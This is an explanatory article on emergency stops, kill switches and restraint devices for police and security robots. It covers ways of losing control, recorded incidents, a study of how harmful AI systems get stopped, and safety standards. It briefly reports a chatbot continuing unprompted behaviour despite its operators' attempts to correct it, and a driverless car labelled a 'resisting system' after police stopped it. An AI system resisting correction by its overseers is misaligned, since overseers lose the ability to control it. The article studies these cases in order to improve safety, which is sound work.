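# Kill switches and restraint devices for police and security robots

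## Police and security robots, and how humans lose control of them

Police and security robots are mobile machines that do part of the work of an officer or guard, such as inspecting a suspected bomb, looking into a room where a gunman is hiding, patrolling a car park or directing traffic. Police bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s. In recent years, police forces have added four-legged machines, drones that fly to emergency calls and, in several Chinese cities, human-shaped robots at road junctions. Officers steer some of these machines by radio, while others navigate on their own. The heaviest weigh more than 300 kg, and any of them can move when nobody wants it to. A kill switch is any means of halting such a machine at once, whether a button on its body or a command from elsewhere. How much it helps depends on the machine and on why people lost control of it.

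Legal scholars have trouble defining robots. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines a robot broadly as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. The paper then ranks robots by autonomy, the degree to which a robot chooses its actions without a person's command for each one. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly from a distance, is at the low end. Some teleoperated robots have added assistance and won't drive into a wall even if the operator steers them there. Under supervisory control, the person names a destination, watches, and keeps an override, meaning the power to stop, restart or take over the robot against its current commands. A 2026 student project described in Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* works roughly this way. An officer picks a route on a dashboard, and the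 robot patrols it alone, inside lanes that people have marked out beforehand. Under executive control, the person supplies only a high-level goal. One robot can move up and down this scale in a single shift, so it is more useful to ask which tasks the software handles than whether the robot is autonomous.

### The machines in use

Bomb-disposal robots are the closest to pure teleoperation. The T7, made by the American defence company L3Harris, runs on tracks, weighs 322 kg and can lift more than 113 kg close to its body. The operator drives it and moves its arm with a haptic controller, a hand grip that pushes back when the gripper meets resistance. The software automates little. L3Harris' *T7 Robotic System* (2026) lists presets that bring the arm to a stored pose and a rewind function for the arm's movements. Britain is buying 50 of the smaller T4, which has similar controls, for £32 million.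 According to *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, published by DE&S, the defence ministry's purchasing arm, army and navy teams will use them to support the emergency services. The operator also decides what the robot carries. In Dallas in 2016, police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive charge that killed a gunman.

Four-legged robots can climb stairs and go through doors, where tracked robots struggle. The best known is Spot, a 75-pound machine from Boston Dynamics. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports, from company data, that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use it. The United States alone has 466 bomb squads (Boston Dynamics, *Spot Joins Montgomery County PA Sheriff's Bomb Squad*). Even if those 60 teams were all American bomb squads, only about one squad in eight would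 have a Spot, so "standard" overstates its use. An officer watches Spot's video feed, decides what it should do and steers it from a tablet. The software maps the surroundings, places each foot and keeps the robot upright. Spot can also run routes without anyone steering, though in police work a person usually controls it.

Wheeled patrol robots rely more on software and less on a human operator. Knightscope, a Californian company, rents out the K5, a 190 kg cone-shaped robot that patrols car parks and pavements. One struck a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016. Clients set the K5's patrol schedule through a browser page and can order it to park or sound an alarm, but nobody drives it; the software picks the path and steers around pedestrians. Donaldson, in *Knightscope K5 robot*, equates this with "Level 5 autonomy", the top grade on the scale for self-driving cars. This overstates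 its autonomy, because Level 5 means driving anywhere a person could, and the K5 keeps to smooth ground at up to 3 mph on sites that company engineers have surveyed in advance. Other patrol machines carry more risk. Becher (2025), in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*, describes the RT-G, a 270-pound sphere that can reach 22 mph and carries net launchers, tear gas and stun grenades.

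Police drones fall somewhere in between. Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of their headquarters in 2018, and by 2023 the drones had responded to more than 16,000 calls. According to Isaacs and colleagues, operators in a control centre fly the drones and tell officers on the ground what they see. The flight software holds the drone steady, and on patrols it can follow a preset route by itself.

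The first humanoid police robots mostly do traffic duty. In Hangzhou, the technology firm SUPCON has put 15 of its T2 robots on the streets since May 2026. The T2 is 1.88 m tall, moves on wheels and has no power of arrest. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), it moves between preset positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, though police teams can monitor and dispatch it through a central platform. Its software identifies riders without helmets and issues spoken warnings. SUPCON claims that the robots have given more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly helmet and stop-line offences have fallen by over 40 per cent, but Reuters could not verify these figures. Another humanoid, Hangxing No. 2, patrolled preset routes at the Hangzhou Marathon, according to Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou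 Marathon* (2026), a state newspaper report based largely on the maker's claims.

Claims about walking humanoids need more care. Becher lists the two-legged PM01 as handling traffic control and street patrols in Shenzhen, but BGR's *Terrifying Humanoid Robots Are Now Patrolling The Streets Of China*, despite its title, describes the PM01's outing with police there as a first trial. Reports in September 2026 described a robot police station in the Bantian area, with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and patrol cars, but NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* relies partly on social media posts for its account.

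### From sensors to motors

All of these machines use the same control sequence. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own motion. The controller, which is the onboard computer and its software, combines those measurements with any human commands and calculates a movement. Motor drives, the electronics between the battery and the motors, then supply the motors with the current to make that movement.

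On the K5, the chain starts with six lidar units, which measure distance by laser, and 13 sonar sensors. Encoders count the turns of the wheels, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Mapping software uses these readings to build a plan of the site and locate the robot on it. The controller then chooses a path and a speed for each of the two driven wheels, which have separate motors. The robot turns when one wheel runs faster than the other. On a teleoperated T7, the operator's eyes and judgement replace most of the mapping and planning. Her commands reach the controller by radio, and the rest of the chain, from controller to tracks, is much the same.

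The reliability of a stop depends on where it breaks this chain. An order to halt goes to the controller, which must be running and carry it out. A device between the controller and the motor drives can block or limit the controller's commands, whatever the software computes. A switch between the battery and the motors can cut power to the motors without relying on software. Covering the sensors is the least reliable method, because a blinded robot may halt or keep driving.

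Spot has stops at two of these places. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, a guide for users of the company's software, describes a button on the robot's rear that cuts power to the motors and a software stop that does a similar job over the network. Delay also matters, because at top speed a K5 covers about 1.3 m in one second and an RT-G covers nearly 10 m.

### Kinds of stop, and the safe state

An emergency stop is narrower than a kill switch, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It is the standardised safety function on a machine that a person triggers by hand to avert harm, usually with a red button. It works only if somebody sees the danger and can reach the button. A remote stop is a halt ordered over a radio or network link. Rainbow Robotics, the South Korean maker of the four-legged RBQ robot, lists emergency stop, remote stop and speed limit as separate features in its *Emergency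 Stop Procedures*. Users should allow about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on a slope.

A "restraint collar" (not a standard engineering term) is a device fitted to a robot that limits or halts it independently of the robot's own controller, which cannot override it. Its fictional forerunner is the "restraining bolt" of *Star Wars*, which owners fix to a droid's body to keep it obedient. A collar need not go around a neck or stop the robot altogether. It might hold a patrol robot to walking pace, or cut the motors when the robot leaves a permitted area.

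An emergency stop must halt the motors and also leave the robot in a safe state, meaning that the stop itself does not cause harm. A K5 on level ground can simply stand still. Spot is dynamically stable, meaning it needs power to stay upright, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns developers that an abrupt power cut makes it drop. The company therefore offers two levels of software stop, defined in its *E-Stop Service*. One cuts power immediately, and the other has the robot try to halt and sit down first, which requires a controller that can still sit the robot down. A drone has to land, because it becomes a falling object if it loses motor power over a crowd. A bomb-disposal robot with a live device in its gripper may need to hold on to it.

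A robot can also fail to halt when it needs to (a missed stop) or halt through error, fault or malice when no danger justifies it (a false stop). Making a robot quicker to stop tends to reduce missed stops but increase false ones. A false stop can be serious for police, because a robot that freezes in a doorway during a siege blocks the officers behind it.

### Five ways of losing control

Losses of control have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Most look alike to a bystander, who sees a robot that is doing something it should not and does not stop.

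The simplest way to lose control of a robot is through a fault, when a part breaks or misreads its surroundings. AsiaOne reported that strong sunlight and rain can affect the T2's cameras and radar, although SUPCON says the robot recognises violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A traffic robot that fails to detect a cyclist while rolling to its next position is out of control even if nobody intends harm. A robot can also hit somebody without being broken. According to purelyboba's *Operational Safety*, a school's summary of the rules for Spot, the robot may collide with people even with obstacle detection switched on. The remedy is a stop that reaches the motors without passing through the part that failed. If the control software has frozen, it cannot carry out a halt command, but a button that cuts motor power still works for anyone close enough to press it.

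When a robot loses its link to the operator, the operator can neither command it nor stop it remotely. A bomb-disposal robot might lose its link in a concrete basement, for example. L3Harris gives its T7 robot a radio range of over 1,000 m with a clear line of sight but guarantees only about 300 m without one, and sells a fibre-optic cable as an alternative. Bomb squads may also use jammers, so the company shields the T7 to work near them. Patrol robots depend on the phone network, and Knightscope told Donaldson that it had encountered unexpected outages even in big cities.

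A robot that has lost contact with its operator can't receive a stop order, so it has to react to the loss of signal. One method is a heartbeat signal, a message sent at fixed intervals whose absence makes the robot stop. Spot's software stop works this way, although since version 3.3 of its software the robot can run without that service. Another method is to drive back into range. Boland's *Robots Roll Toward More Missions* describes an upgrade for US Navy bomb-disposal robots that had them retrace their route to restore communications. In a patent on uspto.report, the robot stores time-stamped waypoints as it travels and, when the operator's signal ceases, visits them in reverse order back to its starting point. Which response is safer depends on the scene. Retracing the route is sensible in an empty basement, but less so if officers have since filled the corridor the robot came through.

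An intruder can take control of a robot while its connection keeps working normally. Someone who stole a client's password for a patrol robot's browser page could send the robot away from the door it was guarding and then let accomplices in. The heartbeat signal would not stop the robot, because the connection is still working and the intruder's computer may be the one maintaining it. Passwords, encryption and other checks on who is giving orders are the first defence. If they fail, people on the spot need a way to stop the robot without using the captured network, and someone has to lock the intruder out before the robot restarts. Knightscope says its machines have run for over two million hours without a major security incident, but that is the company's account of its own product.

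When an authorised operator misuses a robot, every technical check passes. Becher writes that in a 2024 hotel standoff in Texas, a bomb-squad robot released tear gas and then pinned an armed man who had fired on it. An officer could have used identical commands to pin a man who had already surrendered, and nothing in the robot's electronics would have distinguished the two cases. Giving that officer a stop control would not help, because he would not want to use it. Either somebody else, such as a supervisor watching the same video, must be able to stop the robot, or it must have limits on speed and force that the operator cannot lift. Kelly reports that Boston Dynamics asks police customers to explain how they will use Spot before it ships one, but this screening provides no way to stop the robot after delivery.

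Last, the software may pursue the wrong goal, so that the robot competently does something nobody wanted even though nothing is broken, the link is up and the operator is honest. A security robot with orders to keep people out of a closed garage might block a paramedic who is trying to reach a casualty there. The T7's presets leave almost no room for such an error, and the T2's fixed positions leave little. A robot under executive control has more room for error because it fills in whatever the goal left out. Self-diagnosis may raise no alarm, so a person has to notice the problem. An emergency stop will then halt the robot, but someone must correct the goal before pressing "restart", or the robot will go back to the same task with the same instructions. Until then, the useful protection is a limit on where the robot can go and how hard it can push, which must hold whatever goal its software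 is pursuing. This is the main argument for a restraint collar.

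## Recorded losses of control and what ended them

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped and what stops them. He reports the results in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Most of the incidents involve software alone and few involve robots, but his breakdown by type of harm is relevant to robots, and individual cases provide some of the detail missing from the numbers.

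### Perez's count

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 from the incident reports. Where their classifications differed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed beforehand. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

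In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its own product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only the remaining 32 resembled a kill switch. These were real-time technical stops, in which a cutoff inside the system worked while the harm was under way.

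The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, and a button would not help at any point with many of the harms, such as a deepfake already in circulation.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 incidents, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. His simplest example, which is not in the database, is a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A robot with a red stop button on its back also depends on bystanders to press it.

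In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible but unavailable. Perez concluded that in 506 of them a means of halting the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make the owner use it. In the other 126, the obstacle was technical, because somebody would first have had to build a means of halting the system.

### Why robots differ from the rest

The totals lean towards law because of the kinds of cases in the database. A typical entry is COMPAS, which scored defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. It would have been easy to switch off, but the judges who heard challenges to it let it run, and nobody else stepped in. By contrast, the owner of a robot that is about to hit somebody has every right to stop it, but the collision may be over in a second, and nothing on the machine detects the danger in time.

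Perez's figures for the 632 incidents fit this explanation. He calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with limited human supervision. This definition covers a patrolling K5 but probably not a bomb-disposal robot under an officer's direct control.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal element missing | Technical element missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
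| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Robots make up a small part of these numbers. The 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical stop were 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Of the 51 physical harms without a technical stop, 9 involved robots and 15 involved vehicles. Another 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Because the two groups overlap, the finding is based on at most 17 robots, and probably closer to nine.

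Perez also found that stops were more common among autonomous systems, occurring in 32 per cent of the 120 incidents with agentic systems and 18 per cent of those with non-agentic ones. He can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether such machines pose greater risks. Most stops in the study are decisions by institutions, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the machines had better stopping mechanisms. For example, Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, although it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

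The study's database holds only reported incidents, so it surely misses successful stops, such as a guard pressing a button in time, because they don't make news. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores are 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them hard, and changed five. The models were even less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was.

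The legal share depends heavily on one coding rule, which always counts AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap. Perez used this rule to settle disputed cases, and he estimates that recoding those cases as technical would lower the share from 80 to 68 per cent. The breakdown in the table is exploratory. He did not register it in advance, and he sorted systems into vehicles, robots and chatbots by reading incident titles.

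The overall rate of non-stopping is better supported. It is 83 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and Perez's rule for close calls worked against his own thesis. The pattern for robots is plausible, but it is based on too few machines to give a reliable percentage.

### The patrol robot and the toddler

Perez's example of a missing technical stop is the collision between a Knightscope K5 and a small child on 7 July 2016. The robot was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto with nobody steering it, as is usual for a K5. Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, reported that the robot was 5 feet tall and the boy was 16 months old.

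The boy's mother and Knightscope gave different accounts of what happened next. Maxim's *Was This 300-Pound Robot Falsely Accused of Assault?* quoted a television interview in which the mother said that the robot hit her son's head, that he fell face down and that the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward". Knightscope (2016) responded with its first incident report, which said that the child had left his guardians and run towards the machine, and that it veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, and it stopped, according to the company's statement in The Robot Report (2016). The boy had a scrape and minor bruising.

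The K5 was doing its ordinary job when it failed to avoid a small, fast-moving person, and the AI Incident Database classes the collision as unintentional. A Geekologie blog post, *300-Pound Mall Security Guard Robot Goes Rogue, Knocks Down Kid* (2016), compared the robot to a predator. Neither the mother's account nor the company's supports the word "rogue" in the headline.

By Knightscope's account, the robot's own reaction to contact ended the episode, but by the mother's account, nothing did. Perez records no stop and notes that the robot resumed its patrol once the path was clear. *Stanford Shopping Center* (The Mercury News, 2016) reported that the mall then took its robots off duty for a time. The parents also said that a guard had told them of another child hurt days earlier, which, if true, gave the mall reason to act sooner.

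A remote stop would have been too slow, because someone would have had to be watching that robot at that moment. An emergency stop button would have helped only a parent who was already beside the robot and knew where to press. The best safeguard for this case is an automatic stop that cuts motor power at the first contact anywhere on the robot's body and keeps the robot still until a person has checked what it hit.

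### The car that drove away from police

In 2022 a police officer in San Francisco stopped a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise, and the taxi, controlled by its driving software, pulled away. A driverless car is not a security robot, but the case shows what can happen when police try to stop a machine with nobody inside. Perez labels the car a "resisting system", one of only two in his 1,213 incidents. The other is the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept adding an unprompted political theme to its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Because Grok has no body, its behaviour is not evidence about robots.

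Cruise said that its car had yielded to the police vehicle and then pulled over at the nearest safe location, as intended. On this account, the software was following a rule for traffic stops, not defying anyone. The officer had no way of knowing about the rule, and there was no driver to tell him. Cruise had an obvious interest in describing the event that way. Still, Perez's label is hard to reconcile with his coding, which records that a real-time technical stop was available and worked. The database's title for the incident uses the phrase "allegedly bolted", which suggests an escape, though nobody has shown that there was one.

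The officer got the car to halt but had no way to keep it stopped, and it started moving again by itself. An external control or a direct line to the company's staff could have held it in place until a person released it. Police or firefighters who don't own a patrol robot need the same feature to work safely around it.

### The dancing robot

An entertainment robot at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced too close to a table and scattered plates and chopsticks as it swung its arms. *The robot didn’t go rogue*, a newspaper-style opinion column by Boran, describes a video in which several employees wrestle it back while one of them uses a phone, apparently trying to stop it through an app. Haidilao, the restaurant chain, later said that the robot had been in "celebration mode" and that a customer had asked for it to come closer than usual.

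According to the company's account, people had chosen both the robot's routine and the spot where it performed it. The robot lacked a limit that kept its arms still whenever somebody stood within their reach. The software did not generate its own plan, and it may not even have malfunctioned.

The employees stopped the robot with their own strength. It is unclear whether it had an emergency stop; if it did, the staff either didn't know about it or couldn't reach it. A large button on the robot's body would have been quicker to use than an app, but whoever pressed it would have had to reach past the moving arms. A wireless stop carried by a waiter would avoid that problem, but it would have to stop the robot without making it fall onto a table of boiling broth.

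Restaurant staff could hold this robot back, but nobody could restrain a large bomb-disposal robot by hand, so physical force can't replace a stop control on heavier machines.

### The Macau "arrest"

On the evening of 12 March 2026, a 70-year-old woman in Macau stopped on a pavement to look at her phone, turned round and found a humanoid robot directly behind her. She shouted at it, and it raised its arms. Two police officers arrived and led the robot away, one with a hand on its shoulder. The woman went to hospital with palpitations, returned home the next morning and declined to make a complaint.

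*World's first 'robot arrest'* (Zee News, 2026) describes a much milder incident than its headline, which refers to a humanoid "harassing" an elderly woman. The robot, a Unitree G1 that an education centre used for promotion, had stopped behind the woman because the pavement was too narrow to pass. A man in his fifties was testing its navigation with a mixture of manual and autonomous control. The robot's raised arms, which many viewers took for surrender, were reportedly a programmed response to obstacles. Police impounded the robot and gave the centre a formal warning.

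A kill switch would not have helped her, because the robot was already standing still when it frightened her. She needed the robot to stop several metres earlier or an operator to be close enough to speak to her. Blame is also hard to assign because the man and the navigation software shared control. Zee News does not say which of them brought the robot so close, and only a log of commands could show that.

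### The Cologne case

The most serious allegation comes from Cologne. Police said that shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.2 m tall approached a 16-year-old girl from behind on a busy nightlife street, touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. Its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion allegedly filmed and livestreamed it. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* reported that police had seized the robot and both phones but that neither suspect faced charges.

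Investigators are still trying to establish whether somebody steered the robot live, somebody had programmed its movements, or it acted on its own. The owner denies the allegation and says the robot bumped into the girl while avoiding a passer-by. Longer videos weaken that defence because they appear to show the sexual movements continuing after the contact. Freund, in *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige*, found videos of earlier outings in which the same robot made similar movements in front of young women. She also quotes Ralf Beck, an automation engineer in Düsseldorf, who says an owner can teach such a robot a sequence of movements, but somebody normally has to trigger it from an app or a remote control. This suggests that people misused the robot, though Beck was describing how these robots usually work and had not examined this one.

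Several headlines blamed the robot. Associated Press' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) attributes the groping to the machine, but the report describes two human suspects. The full headline of Digital Trends' *What's next for humanoid robots?* predicts "groping and sexual assault", though the article concedes that the investigation has not established independent action. Digitalic's Italian headline, *Robot "arrestato" Colonia per molestie sessuali a una sedicenne* (2026), says the robot was "arrested", but the article corrects this by explaining that police seized it as evidence, as they did the phones.

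People ended this episode too. Associated Press describes a video in which one of the young men shouts at the robot and pulls it backwards after it makes sexual gestures. The police arrived too late to intervene because they received the emergency call at 00:20, about half an hour after the encounter. When officers found the robot, it was in the boot of a car.

Which stop would have helped depends partly on who was in control. If the owner was steering, a remote stop on his own phone would not have helped the girl. If the robot was running a stored routine or hit her by accident, he could have used the remote stop if he wanted to. Only an emergency stop on the robot's body could have been used by the girl or her friends under all three explanations. They would have had to know where it was and get close enough to press it while the machine was moving against her, which would be hard for a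 frightened teenager.

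## The emergency stop on the robot itself

Pressing the red button on a robot's body opens electrical contacts. A safety circuit registers the change, the motors lose their torque (turning force), and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest. Robot makers took this arrangement from factory machinery. It suits a robot on tracks or four wheels, but a robot that needs power to stay upright can fall onto the person who pressed the button.

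### From the button to standstill

An emergency stop button latches, meaning it stays down once pressed, and the machine can't run again until someone twists it, pulls it or turns a key. Torzillo says in *designing e stop switches* that latching distinguishes it from a switch that merely turns equipment off. Current flows through the button's closed contacts while the robot runs, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so these faults stop the robot instead of silently disabling the button.

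A single pair of contacts could still weld together. Designers therefore run two circuits from the button, and a safety controller compares them. If only one circuit opens, the controller stops the robot anyway and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. The switches that cut power to the motors are duplicated too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens reference design in which two contactors, or heavy-duty relays, can each cut the power if the other sticks. Many motor drives can do the same job internally with a "safe torque off" function, which blocks the pulses that make the motor turn but leaves the electronics running.

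A robot can still move after its motors lose torque. A wheeled robot coasts, or rolls away on a ramp, and a raised arm sinks. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, warns that gravity can still pull down an unbraked vertical axis after the compressed-air supply is safely off. The usual remedy is a brake that is held open by electric current and closed by a spring when the power goes. Some makers leave the torque on instead. According to ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, the button on one of the company's robots halts the drive motors but maintains torque so that the robot does not slide on slopes, which works only while the battery and motor control are working.

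Releasing the button can also be dangerous. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide for users of a research robot, warns that a robot that was navigating when it stopped may still have its old goal and start moving towards it immediately. It could hit a guard who has bent down to look for damage. The guide tells users to clear the area first and, if in doubt, to restart the navigation software. It would be safer if the robot discarded its goal at every emergency stop, because users wouldn't have to remember these precautions.

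### What ISO 13850 requires

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), which has been under periodic review since October 2025. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must last until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The Hertfordshire robot, as its guide describes it, appears to fail that last requirement.

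Under the standard, an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. If a robot has pinned a man to the floor, as a bomb-squad robot did in Texas in 2024, a stop that locks its arm leaves him trapped. Some auxiliary equipment may also have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece. On a police robot, a close equivalent is a gripper holding a live explosive device.

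Designers must also make sure that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A parent who sees a robot rolling towards a child has no time to consider whether it is on a slope or carrying something dangerous. The designer must plan for these situations in advance, because the standard requires the stop to leave the machine in a safe state.

Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop button may supplement other safeguards but not replace them. Leuze ranks it below technical protective measures because a person has to trigger it. On a patrol robot, those measures would include sensors that slow it near people and a bumper that cuts the motors on contact.

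### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to motor power. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* defines category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, which cuts the power immediately, and category 1 as a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power while they brake and then lose it. In category 2, the power stays on after the stop. The table applies these definitions to two kinds of police robot.

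| Category | Motor power | Permitted as an emergency stop? | Four-wheeled patrol robot | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Yes | Coasts, or stops on its brakes | Falls |
| 1 | On while stopping, then off | Yes | Slows under control, then stands unpowered | Stops walking, then falls unless it has sat down or has support |
| 2 | On throughout | No | Halts, ready to move again | Stands and balances |

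A motor that is actively braking can stop a heavy robot sooner than friction can, so category 0 doesn't always give the shortest stop. ISO 13850 leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment. It does not list category 2 as an option, and wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 may not be used to shut down a machine in the event of danger. A software error could move a robot that is standing still with live motors. ROBOTIS' torque-holding stop resembles category 2 unless the power goes off later.

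Motor drives have corresponding built-in functions. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, safe torque off corresponds to category 0, and a timed function called safe stop 1 corresponds to category 1. On Doosan Robotics' robot arms, users can set the emergency stop to either function, according to the company's *Safety-rated Stop Function*. For the protective stop, which a sensor triggers, users can also choose a version that keeps the power on.

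The main difficulty with humanoids, shown in the table's last column, is that an emergency stop may not use the only category that leaves a walking robot on its feet.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The stopping distance of a robot is

s = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the press and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. Take a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, about the pace of a person walking briskly, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 3 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m before the brakes act and 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m while they do, so it stops after 0.675 m.

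The braking term grows with the square of the speed. At 3 m/s, the same robot needs 2.1 m to stop, more than three times as far. The RT-G patrol sphere, at its reported top speed of 22 mph, would need about 18 m with the same delay and brakes. Poor grip also increases the stopping distance. If ice cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot in the first example travels 1.425 m.

The delay t covers the contacts, the safety controller and the drives, plus the radio link if the stop command is sent remotely. It does not include the time a person takes to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, the robot travels another 1.5 m, more than twice its own stopping distance.

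Factories use this kind of calculation to decide how far from a machine to place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. A patrol robot carries its sensors, so they must detect people far enough ahead for it to stop in time. In the first example, the stop takes 0.7 s, and a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 m in that time. The sensors must therefore detect her at least 1.7 m away, and farther away for a child running at the robot.

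The formula works less well for legged robots. If a walking robot receives the stop command while one foot is in the air, it has to put that foot down and may need another step to absorb its momentum. Its stopping distance therefore depends on when in its stride somebody presses the button.

### How reliable the stop is

An emergency stop button that works when the robot is new may not work three years later. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control circuits, grades them by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers first work out the level they need based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could still get out of the way. They then estimate the circuit's average probability of a dangerous failure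 per hour. If that probability is too high for the required level, they must improve the design.

A failure counts as dangerous only if it would cause a missed stop, not a false one. The estimate of dangerous failures depends on how long the parts last, whether a second circuit can take over, and how many faults the self-tests catch. Designers of redundant circuits also have to consider single causes, such as overheating or a short circuit, that could disable both circuits at once. They score their precautions against such causes and need at least 65 points out of 100.

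Suppose a stop function suffers one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the boundary between levels c and d. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year runs five million hours in total, so about five stop functions will fail each year. A failure leads to an injury only if the robot endangers someone before the fault is found, a working stop would have prevented the harm, and nothing else prevents it. Guards who test the button at the start of every shift would find most such faults within hours.

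Better circuits fail much less often. Doosan Robotics reports a failure rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for its emergency stop, which is level e. At that rate, the same fleet would have one failed emergency stop about every seven years. The company's protective stop, which is level d, has a rate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and would fail about twice a year across the fleet. Both figures are the manufacturer's own and are for a robot arm.

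This arithmetic assumes that parts fail at random and independently. Software mistakes are instead present from the design stage, and IFA attributes a large share of such built-in faults to software. If all 1,000 robots run the same program, one mistake can disable all 1,000 stops in the same situation. A failure rate per hour doesn't account for these mistakes, or for a bystander who never presses the button. The standard addresses software mistakes through rules for how engineers write and check safety software.

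### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

A walking robot can be dangerous without power, but the procedure assumes that an unpowered machine is harmless. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". Their robot's safe state is standing still under active control, which depends on the same software that a stop is supposed to protect people from.

An 80 kg robot, roughly the weight of the two-legged 4NE1 made by the German company Neura Robotics, might have a centre of mass that drops 0.8 m in a fall. This would release about 630 J (mass × gravity × height, or 80 × 9.81 × 0.8). The same robot walking at 1.5 m/s has only 90 J of kinetic energy, so a badly chosen stop could release seven times the energy it was meant to remove. A person underneath would absorb only part of the 630 J, and how much would depend on where the robot hit. If the robot topples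 stiffly, the parts furthest from its feet move fastest, and the head of a robot 1.7 m tall would hit the ground at about 7 m/s.

Humanoid makers said in a mid-2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Mint, that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the robots work in cages, as Agility's do at a car-parts factory, and because they are still getting heavier.

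Ding and colleagues tested how far ordinary safety engineering could be applied to a Unitree G1, the model involved in the Macau incident. The robot carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell, with a conveyor closing off most of the cell and a light curtain guarding the open side. Breaking the light beam or pressing a button sent a stop order through industrial safety equipment to the robot, which was supposed to halt and keep its balance until someone reset the system by hand. Established methods can rate this chain only up to the point where the order leaves the safety controller, because the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware and its balancing software has no known failure rate. Siemens sells the equipment on the certifiable side, but the paper does not claim to certify the whole chain. It tentatively compares the standing halt to category 1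 but leaves open whether the power ever goes off, which is the difference between categories 1 and 2.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on its posture and motion when somebody presses the emergency stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a separate fallback controller then takes over and tries to bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. The paper defines the robot's state as stoppable if this controller has more than a chosen probability of succeeding within a time limit and without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint.

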